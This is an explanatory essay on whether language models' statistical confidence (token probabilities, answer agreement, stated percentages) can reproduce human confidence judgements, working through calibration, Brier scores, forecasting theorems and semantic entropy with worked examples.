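# Whether human confidence judgements can be reproduced by statistical confidence in language models

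## What a confidence judgement is and where a language model's numbers come from

A confidence judgement is an assessment of how likely a claim is to be true. The claim is often an answer the judge has just given. Psychologists have long studied these judgements in people. Computer scientists now collect what appear to be the same judgements from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time.

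In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) use the example question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Suppose somebody asks a friend and a chatbot this question, and both reply "Yes, I'm 90% sure." Both can be tested the same way, by collecting many of their answers labelled "90%" and checking whether about nine in ten are right, which is roughly what it means for confidence to be calibrated. But the friend's number came perhaps from a memory of the credits and some sense of how reliable such memories are, while the chatbot's came from a calculation over text. Whether the chatbot's number can stand in for the friend's depends on what each one measures and what somebody wants it for.

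### Feeling, belief and report

The friend is 90% sure of a proposition, which is the claim a sentence makes. Different sentences can express the same proposition. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually written as a number from 0 to 1. Keeling and Street treat credences as mental states that, together with a person's preferences, explain what the person does. Economists often use the term to mean only a number that an observer can work out from someone's choices.

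A confidence judgement differs slightly from a credence because it is about a chosen answer. If the friend's credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.3, she should say "No", and her confidence in that answer should be 0.7. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) defines confidence this way, as the probability that a person's choice matches the true state of the world, given the internal states available to the person. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) treats such judgements as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

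People use "how confident you are" to mean a feeling of sureness, a degree of belief or a reported number, often without distinguishing them, but the three can differ. The friend might stake money at nine to one on Fincher without feeling anything in particular, and then say "maybe 60%" because the other person at the table works in film. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) point out in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people adjust the confidence they express to protect their reputations.

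Mathematical models of human confidence distinguish between belief and report. *dynConfiR*, a software package for fitting such models, computes an internal confidence variable and compares it with a set of thresholds. The reported rating is one plus the number of thresholds that the variable exceeds. Suppose two people both have an internal variable of 0.8 and answer on a three-point scale. A person with thresholds at 0.5 and 0.75 reports a 3, while a person with thresholds at 0.6 and 0.9 reports a 2, even though they are equally sure. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2025) found that reports and experience do not always change together either. So even in humans, "the confidence judgement" is not a single quantity that a machine could match.

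### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Software first splits the input into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. An embedding layer then turns each ID into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for tokens that appear in similar contexts. The lists pass through a stack of processing blocks (a design called the transformer), and each block revises each token's list based on the tokens around it. The model uses the last block's output to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

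Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called softmax converts them. If token *k* has logit *x*ₖ, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the order of the scores. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1. *T* is the temperature, which the user sets.

Suppose only three tokens can follow "Who directed Fight Club?", and their logits are 2 for "David", 1 for "Quentin" and 0 for "Sofia". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of "David" rises to about 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 51% at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities without changing what the model has learned.

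To write an answer, the program picks one token at a time at random, and each token's chance of being picked is its probability. This is called sampling. If the program picks "David", it adds the word to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and samples again, this time perhaps picking "Fincher". The probability of a whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Users can also restrict sampling, for instance to the *k* most likely tokens, and heavy restriction produces very consistent answers whatever the model has learned. Keeling and Street argue that if any setting should count as undistorted, it is unrestricted sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1.

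The network learns to produce these logits during training. Developers have it predict each next token in enormous amounts of text, penalise it more the less probability it gave the actual next token, and adjust its parameters to reduce the penalty. A model trained only this way is a base model, and its 67% for "David" is an estimate of how often text of this kind continues with "David". Chatbots are post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer or to earn rewards for good answers. Their token probabilities also reflect this extra training, so it is harder to say what those probabilities estimate.

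*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions across 23 models. Tuning generally made the models' internal probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones but less well calibrated, while it improved the calibration of the percentages that the models wrote out. A claim about "the confidence of language models" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the models are base or instruction-tuned, and whether confidence means internal probabilities or written percentages.

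### Three readings of a machine's confidence

Researchers usually measure a language model's confidence in one of three ways. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, or to "True" when the prompt is "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" Answer agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is.

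These measures can disagree about a single answer. Suppose a model gives the exact reply "David Fincher" a probability of 55%, other replies that name him, such as "It was Fincher", a total of 25%, and replies that name other directors the remaining 20%. Someone draws ten samples, and eight of them name Fincher. When they then ask the model how sure it is, it writes "90%".

| Reading | Value |
|---|---|
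| Token probability of "David Fincher" | 55% |
| Answer agreement | 80% |
| Stated confidence | 90% |

The token probability of 55% is lower than the 80% agreement rate because it counts only one phrasing of the answer, while agreement counts all of them. The gap between 80% and 90% has no such simple explanation. The model produces "90%" by sampling from its probabilities for the text that follows a question about how sure it is, and nothing in that procedure makes the number match either of the other figures. Keeling and Street stress that the model could have written other percentages on the same occasion.

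Each reading has practical limits. Companies often withhold the token probabilities of their commercial models. Measuring agreement requires running the model once for each sample. Stated confidence takes little computation and anyone can get it, but it may not behave like a probability. Terranova and colleagues found models that stated less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer to a four-option question, even though a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

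The disagreements in real models are much larger than in the example. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Accuracy was the same in both cases because the answers were the same. A token probability always depends on the preceding text, so changing that text can make a model appear doubtful or confident about the same answer.

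Stated confidence shifts in a similar way. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models for their confidence in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. In another format they could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, two points off for a wrong one and nothing for passing. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should always answer. On the questions where they had stated 90 or more, the models passed 26.8% of the time. The same experiment also tested a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its sampled answers will disagree. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to this signal, with a rank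 correlation of 0.086, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Those five models came from one family and were small, with at most seven billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's largest systems. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, judging the age of a text's author. Average stated confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 across models, and the number predicted which model had produced it far better than whether the answer was right. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to state significantly higher confidence when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). This may be partly because models use so little of the scale. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which more than three quarters of stated confidences between 0 and 100 fell on just three values.

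Of the three readings, answer agreement has the closest counterpart in psychology. Steyvers and Peters compare it with Asher Koriat's theory that people feel more certain the more the candidate answers they think of agree with one another. If Koriat is right, drawing ten samples from a model crudely imitates, from outside the model, something people do in their heads when they judge how sure they are.

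### Three senses of "reproduce"

Whether a machine can reproduce human confidence judgements is at least three questions. The first is whether the machine's confidence tracks its own accuracy as well as a person's confidence tracks theirs. The second is whether the machine gives the same numbers as people on each question, high where they are sure and low where they are doubtful. The third is whether the machine has the same kind of state, meaning something that does the job a credence does in a person.

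A person and a machine can be equally reliable and still have different confidence levels. Suppose a person is 90% sure of her answers about films and 60% sure of her answers about chemistry, and is right at exactly those rates. A machine whose confidence is 60% on films and 90% on chemistry, and which is also right at those rates, is just as reliable, but its confidence differs from hers on every question.

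Matching confidence numbers don't guarantee equal reliability unless the answers are also the same. A machine could copy people's average confidence on each question and attach it to its own, different answers. If both are 80% sure, but people are right 80 times in 100 and the machine only 50, people's confidence matches their accuracy and the machine's is too high.

Experiments that compare models with people question by question also need careful reading because they measure disagreement within a group rather than individual confidence. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) measures human uncertainty as the entropy of a group's answers, which is zero when everyone picks the same option and largest when the group splits evenly. Across questions, some measures of model uncertainty correlated positively with this entropy, others did not, and one correlated negatively.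 *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) reports especially strong correlations for nine measures, again on multiple-choice questions. These results make it plausible that models find it hard to answer questions that groups of people disagree about. But a class can split evenly over a question even when every pupil is certain of their answer, so the results leave open whether a model's number would match the number that any one person gives.

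A system could pass both of those tests without having anything like a belief. A spreadsheet that listed, for every question in a quiz, the answer most contestants gave and how sure they said they were would match people's numbers and their reliability, but nobody would say it believed the answers. Keeling and Street report that researchers already recognise that a model might be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. They argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, as a claim that the model has a state that plays the same part in producing its behaviour as a credence plays in producing a person's, even if one is realised in silicon and the other in neurons. A model with such a state could still be unreliable, just as people who have credences can be badly overconfident.

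### Two disputed claims

Two claims would limit how far statistical confidence in language models can reproduce human confidence judgements. The stronger is that calibrated confidence requires grounded understanding, where grounding is whatever connects words to the things they are about. An argument for it can be drawn from Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who hold that a language model learns how people write but has no access to what the writing describes, so its probabilities fit the facts only where patterns in text happen to line up with them. They themselves make the weaker claim that a model's outputs may be calibrated but would still lack something essential to judgement. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against the stronger claim in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated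 about the meanings of their answers to open questions and not just about the wording. This result leaves open whether success on question-and-answer tests is the kind of calibration that was supposed to need grounding.

The other claim is that a machine can estimate confidence but only a person can assign it. Estimating confidence means working out how often answers like this one turn out right. Assigning it, in this sense, means standing behind a number and answering for it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe human judgement as a commitment in which people who are wrong can lose relationships and livelihoods. They argue that a model's errors have no consequences for the model, and that no signal of doubt lies behind its "I'm not sure". Steyvers and Peters start from behaviour instead. They count token probabilities as indirect signs of metacognition, and compare them with experiments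 in which rats show greater confidence in a decision by waiting longer for a food reward. A rat can have confidence in that sense without being answerable to anyone, so the disagreement may partly be about whether "confidence" should mean a commitment someone answers for or a signal that shows in behaviour.

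## What calibration demands and what it does not

The rough test of calibration, whether about nine in ten of the answers labelled "90%" are right, has an exact version that covers every level of confidence. Write *C* for the confidence in an answer, and let *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *c* that occurs,

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c)=c$$

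The probability here is a frequency over some set of questions, so the same person or model can be calibrated on one set and not on another. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models had to guess the person's age at death and state how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year margin they stated 34.2% on average, but the real chance was 9.6% according to US life tables. As the task got easier, they tended towards underconfidence. A tester could therefore make the same models look overconfident or underconfident by changing the margin.

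In real data few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort answers into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

*n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. A perfect result is 0. The formula treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so researchers often also report overall overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

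Binning can also hide errors. Suppose a forecaster assigns 61% confidence to claims that are true 69% of the time, and equally often assigns 69% confidence to claims that are true 61% of the time. Both numbers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the measured error is zero even though she is more confident in the claims that are less often true.

### Three forecasters

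Suppose three forecasters assess the same 100 claims, of which 60 are true.

- A says 60% every time.
- B says 90% on 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are true.
- C says 70% on every true claim and 60% on every false one.

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help someone decide which claims to trust. They differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores about 0.81. C scores a perfect 1, because every true claim gets a higher number than every false one.

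C is also badly calibrated. The claims C rates at 70% are all true and the claims C rates at 60% are all false, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.42. Overall overconfidence barely reflects this error. C's average confidence is 66%, only 6 points above the 60% of claims that are true, because C's large underconfidence on the true claims offsets most of the overconfidence on the false ones.

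The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

A is off by 0.4 on the 60 true claims and by 0.6 on the 40 false ones, so its mean squared error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.15 for B and 0.198 for C.

The score splits into parts. Group the claims by the number the forecaster gave them, and let *ȳ* be the share of all claims that are true. Then

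$$B=\bar y(1-\bar y)\;-\;\text{resolution}\;+\;\text{calibration term}$$

The first part, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, depends only on the claims. Resolution is the average squared distance between the share of true claims in each group and the overall share, so it grows as the groups' shares become more different. The calibration term is the average squared distance between each group's number and its share of true claims.

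| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.198 |

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting cases into bins and then labelling each bin. Calibration concerns only the labels. C sorts the cases perfectly but labels the bins badly, so anyone who noticed the pattern could read C's 70% as "true" and C's 60% as "false" and never be wrong. A puts every case in one bin, so nobody could reinterpret A's forecasts this way. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score tests expertise better than calibration alone, because a forecaster's knowledge of the subject shows in how they sort the cases.

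Labels still matter to people who have only the forecasts. Someone who trusted C's numbers and acted on every claim rated above 50% would act on all 40 false claims.

### Why honest reporting scores best

Suppose a forecaster's actual probability for a claim is *q* and she reports *p*. By her own lights, her expected Brier score on that claim is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

Her report does not affect the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If she is 70% sure, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

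Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do best to exaggerate. Expected calibration error does not penalize withholding information. B could say 60% every time, instead of giving her 90% and 30% forecasts, and still get a perfect score of 0.

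The usual penalty for training base models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, is also proper. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on it should remove any miscalibration that a model could easily learn to correct, because each correction would lower the penalty. But a proper score cannot supply information that a forecaster lacks, and A may be honestly reporting that every claim seems 60% likely.

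### What a coherent forecaster expects

Suppose that each day a forecaster reports her actual probability of rain tomorrow, then sees what happens and updates on it. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that if she is coherent, she must expect her probabilities to match the observed frequencies. She is coherent if her probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody could combine bets she thinks fair into one she would lose whatever happens.

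We can select any series of days, such as those on which she said about 30% or those that followed a wet day, as long as we decide whether to include each day using only information available before its weather is known. Otherwise we could pick only the dry days. Dawid showed that if the series goes on forever, she must believe with probability 1 that the share of rainy days in it will converge on her average forecast for those days. Each forecast is her expected value for the outcome given everything she knows, so by her own probabilities each day's error has an expected value of zero. Over a long run such errors average out, much as the share of heads settles at one half when someone keeps tossing a fair coin.

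Dawid found the result disturbing. Suppose that every day a coherent forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and that over many years 80% of days exceed it. By her own probabilities, she has to treat this record as an extraordinary coincidence. She can't correct her next forecast, because it already takes the whole record into account, and correcting it would mean giving two probabilities to one event on the same information. Dawid thought that a sensible person would make the correction anyway. He also accepted a version of Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give probability zero to something that could well happen. A coherent forecaster breaks this rule, because she gives probability zero to being poorly calibrated in the long run, and poor calibration happens all the time. He concluded that coherence might not be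 a universal standard of rationality.

He left open whether some coherent set of probabilities could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none could. Any such forecaster would be miscalibrated in some possible climate, such as one where rain is 20% likely whenever she says 80%. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, gives a simpler example, in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Whatever the weather has been so far, it could follow this rule for long enough to make her record miscalibrated again. Belot used this to prove that the weather sequences on which any given forecaster is calibrated are rare in the topological sense, even though she is certain that she will get one of them.

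Something can be rare in that sense without being improbable, and real weather doesn't depend on the forecast. So Belot's result is a poor guide to how often forecasters fail, but it does count against their being *certain* of success. Some philosophers have tried to save the Bayesian view by relaxing its requirements. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, argues that the charge of arrogance holds against people with exact credences but does not apply as straightforwardly to people whose credences are ranges. Others drop the rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many events. *Deceptive Credences* (2021) replies that some of the resulting credences are misleading rather than modest.

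Joseph Kadane raised a more practical objection in a comment published with Dawid's paper. To have the probabilities the theorem assumes, a forecaster would need to anticipate every future observation and discovery and decide beforehand how each would change her mind. Kadane also pointed out that coherence requires little, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

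The theorem also depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews what happens when forecasters do not learn the outcomes as they go. Such a forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of events she regards as interchangeable only if she also regards them as independent. A person or language model taking an unmarked quiz is in the same position. If one misconception could spoil many answers at once, even a coherent quiz-taker has no reason to be sure that her confidence will match her score.

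### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid's forecaster expects to be calibrated but may not be. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes a forecaster who becomes calibrated whatever the weather does, without needing any beliefs about it. The result was so unexpected that, according to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and seven years passed between the technical report and publication.

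Belot's recipe for defeating a forecaster works when an adversary who chooses the weather can predict her forecast. If she chooses between forecasts at random, she gains an advantage, because even an adversary who knows her method and her odds must choose the weather without knowing which number she will draw.

Hart's proof treats this as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, she could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest 10% and announce it, and over enough days she would be close to calibrated. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in games with finitely many moves, where players may randomise, it makes no difference who chooses a strategy first. The forecaster can therefore do equally well by choosing before the rainmaker, so some randomising strategy must work against every rainmaker.

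That argument shows that a strategy exists but does not provide one. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a method that randomises only between two forecasts that are very close together. Suppose the forecaster uses 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tracks for each number how many more rainy days there have been than it implied, on the days she forecast it. There can never have been too little rain for 0%, or too much for 100%. So either some number has had exactly the right amount of rain, and she uses it, or there are two neighbouring numbers where the lower has had too much rain and the higher too little, and she randomises between them.

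Suppose it has rained on 5 more days than forecast among those a forecaster labelled 40%, and on 5 fewer among those she labelled 50%. She tosses a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts for the next day. (If the two errors differed in size, she would weight the coin.) If it rains, either the 40% error grows by 0.6 or the 50% error shrinks by 0.5. If it stays dry, either the 40% error shrinks by 0.4 or the 50% error grows by 0.5. Whether or not it rains, the total error rises by only 0.05 on average, and a finer scale of forecasts makes this increase smaller.

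The method is slow. Hart proved that about *N*³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of 1/*N*, which means 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million for 1 point. Mathematicians are still improving such guarantees, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) examines how much more slowly the total error can grow. Randomising is not always necessary, since forecasters who never do it can still pass slightly looser versions of the test that treat neighbouring forecasts as nearly the same (*Faster online calibration without randomization*, 2022).

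*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) presents a family of methods that get good scores by correcting past errors instead of looking ahead. If the only requirement is that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain, a forecaster can say 0% on the first day, then 100% after each rainy day and 0% after each dry one. After *T* days, the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at most 1/*T*. Another example requires no observations. Each day a forecaster must name a temperature, and on 90% of days the actual temperature must stay below it. She can meet this requirement perfectly by naming an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

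So calibration alone cannot show that a forecaster, human or machine, understands the subject. Calibrated language models need not work by Foster and Vohra's method, which requires the outcome after every forecast. A model answering a fixed set of test questions usually receives no outcomes, so its calibration must come from something it acquired earlier. That could be very little, since A needed to know only that 60% of the 100 claims were true. Poor calibration does not show a lack of understanding either, since C could tell every true claim from every false one.

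### Whether stronger tests bring knowledge back

An obvious reply is that these tricks exploit a weak test. A can pass by saying 60% because the test doesn't check smaller groups of claims. Suppose B's two groups are claims about films, 90% of which are true, and claims about chemistry, 30% of which are true. A's 60% is then much too low for films and much too high for chemistry. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter test called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups, including overlapping ones. The original motive was fairness, since a predictor can be calibrated for a whole population while treating two clearly different groups within it alike. The paper also shows that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, as it would for A, who could pass only by giving B's forecasts.

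A forecaster can meet much of this demand by bookkeeping too. If forecasts only have to be right on average within each group, Perdomo and Recht's general method reduces to a short rule. The forecaster adds up all past errors (outcome minus forecast), counting each one once for every group that its case shares with today's case, then forecasts 100% if the total is zero or more and 0% otherwise. With *N* groups, the summed error in any group, divided by the total number of forecasts *T*, is at most √(*N*/*T*). For 100 groups and a million forecasts, that is 0.01. Calibration at each level of confidence requires more elaborate weights, but the principle is the same. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes a very general version, in which a sceptic bets against the forecasts. If the sceptic has to reveal each bet before the forecast, the forecaster can prevent the sceptic from ever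 making money.

These guarantees are weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the cases, a bound of 0.01 on its share of the total error allows every forecast in it to be completely wrong. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the calibration error of the worst group, adjusted for the group's size.

Multicalibration requires some more knowledge than calibration alone, but much of it comes from whoever chooses the groups. Someone has to recognise that claims about films and chemistry are worth separating, and be able to tell which group a claim belongs to before knowing whether it is true. A forecaster can then learn by counting that 90% of the claims in one group and 30% in the other are true. She could do this even if the claims were in a language she cannot read, as long as each was labelled by subject.

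A requirement that forecasts be sharp (close to 0% or 100%) as well as calibrated is harder to game. Foster and Hart point out that no method can guarantee a low Brier score on every sequence. If rain is a fair coin toss, no forecaster can expect a score below 0.25 in the long run. A forecaster who does better has picked up on some pattern, for instance that rain in this place nearly always lasts exactly two days. A good Brier score is therefore evidence that the forecaster has information about the outcomes, while good calibration alone is not.

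A good Brier score is weaker evidence about who has the information. Foster and Hart prove that anyone can improve on a miscalibrated forecaster by "calibeating", which means replacing each of her forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she gave the same forecast. Someone who knew nothing about the 100 claims, but learned after each of C's forecasts whether the claim was true, would soon say 100% whenever C said 70% and 0% whenever C said 60%. Her Brier score would end up far better than C's, although all the expertise behind it would be C's. Perdomo and Recht describe a similar method for following several experts at once. With 10 experts and 1,000 forecasts, it guarantees a Brier score at most about 0.001 worse than the best expert's, which means very little if all the experts are bad. A language model has learned from text by many people who knew what they were writing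 about, so a sharp and calibrated model could get its good score from their knowledge in a similar way. Whether that counts as the model's own understanding is part of the argument about grounding.

A forecaster who stays calibrated mainly by correcting for past errors cannot do this on unfamiliar questions without feedback, because there is no record of errors on questions of that kind. Perdomo and Recht also stress that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Calibration on unfamiliar questions can still be trivial. A pupil who has never studied chemistry can take a chemistry test with four options per question, choose at random and state 25% confidence in each answer. She will be well calibrated, because about a quarter of her answers will be right.

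To be both calibrated and sharp on unfamiliar questions, without learning any outcomes, a forecaster has to know something that carries over from other questions. This can be knowledge of her own reliability, which is what a confidence judgement is supposed to assess, rather than knowledge of the subject. For example, a student might have learned that she is usually right when an answer comes to mind at once and usually wrong when she has to search for it, and that could help her in a subject she has barely studied. It is hard to find questions that are really unfamiliar to a language model, because its training text covers so much that a question new to the tester may closely resemble thousands answered in that text.

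## From probabilities of words to confidence in a claim

To test a language model for calibration, researchers need one number for each answer. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability the model gives to the option's letter, such as "B". On an open question, the model divides the probability of a single answer among different wordings, such as "David Fincher" and "It was Fincher".

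### One meaning, many wordings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. No single wording has a probability above 0.5, but the model names Paris 90% of the time. A second model gives "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. It has the same three probabilities, but it names the wrong city half the time.

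Kuhn and colleagues measure the spread of a model's answers by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, as other researchers did for the answers of a group of people. The two models have the same entropy if we count each wording separately, but the first model's entropy falls by about two thirds if we first add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing. Entropy calculated this second way is called semantic entropy.

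| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over wordings | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Probability of the most likely meaning | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 90%, the sentence has a probability of only 35%. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 90% in this example. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this correction has worked in some experiments but has little theory behind it. The correction also still treats paraphrases as different answers, such as "15 pages" and "fifteen pages", an example from *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025).

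Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so researchers sample answers from the model and group them by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question, and then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The question matters because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" When a company withholds its model's probabilities, researchers can instead use each group's share of the sample, which measures how much the answers agree.

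Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts errors, using ten samples per question, six models and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy's discrimination averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for a method that shows the model its own sampled answers and uses the probability it assigns to one of them being true.

Semantic entropy only detects errors that vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. If it had named the wrong variant every time, its semantic entropy would have been zero.

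Calibration can also only be measured for a probability, which entropy is not. For that we need semantic confidence, the probability of the most likely meaning (last row of the table). A model that splits its answers 60/40 between two meanings has the same semantic confidence as one that gives 60% to one meaning and 10% to each of four others, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23.

### Why predicting text might produce calibrated meanings

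Many base models give the right total probability to a meaning, although nobody trains them to do this. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a three-step explanation, of which they fully proved only the first step.

They begin with what they call a collapsing function, *B*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a category, such as "Paris" for both "Paris" and "It's Paris". If *p*(*z* | *x*) is the model's probability of writing the text *z* in reply to the question *x*, the probability of category *k* is

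$$\pi(k\mid x)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The largest of these totals is the semantic confidence, and its category counts as the model's answer. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence is calibrated against the accuracy of these answers.

Suppose a model's semantic confidence is 70% on some set of questions, but its top answer is right on only 60% of them. We could adjust the model on those questions by scaling down the probabilities of every wording of the top answer until they total 60%, and scaling up the rest to total 40%. This raises the logarithmic training penalty by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the top answer is right, and lowers it by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288, on the 40% where it is wrong. The average penalty therefore falls by about 0.023.

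In general, if the top answer is right with frequency *a*, moving the confidence from *c* to *c′* changes the average penalty by

$$a\ln\frac{c}{c'}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-c'}$$

Because the penalty is proper, the average penalty is lowest when *c′* equals *a*. So some adjustment helps exactly when *c* differs from *a*. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over categories exactly when its average penalty can't be lowered by this kind of adjustment, in which the scaling depends only on the semantic confidence.

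The theorem holds for every model and every collapsing function, even one that groups answers by their first letter, so it is not specific to grouping by meaning.

The second step is the assumption that training removes any miscalibration a model could easily learn to correct. Nakkiran and colleagues take it from work by Jarosław Błasiok and others, who proved a similar result for neural networks somewhat larger than those needed to make the correction. Nobody has proved it for real language models. The assumption is fairly modest, though, because it allows a model to be far from the best possible one.

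The third step is to work out when an adjustment is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can only change its confidence in "Paris" by changing the probability of each token. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Paris" 60% of the time and "It's" 40% of the time, and that "It's" leads to "Paris" three times out of four and otherwise to "London". Its confidence in Paris is 90%. To lower this to 80%, the model has to start with "Paris" less often (53%) and with "It's" more often (47%), because only "It's" can lead to London. After "It's", it must then write "Paris" 57% of the time instead of 75%. To give the first word the right probabilities, the model therefore needs some estimate of which answers each opening tends to lead to.

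Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at every point in the answer, a small circuit added to the model can compute the adjusted token probabilities. A model could therefore represent the adjustment easily, but the proof doesn't show that a model would learn it in training. The claim that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers is therefore also partly conjecture.

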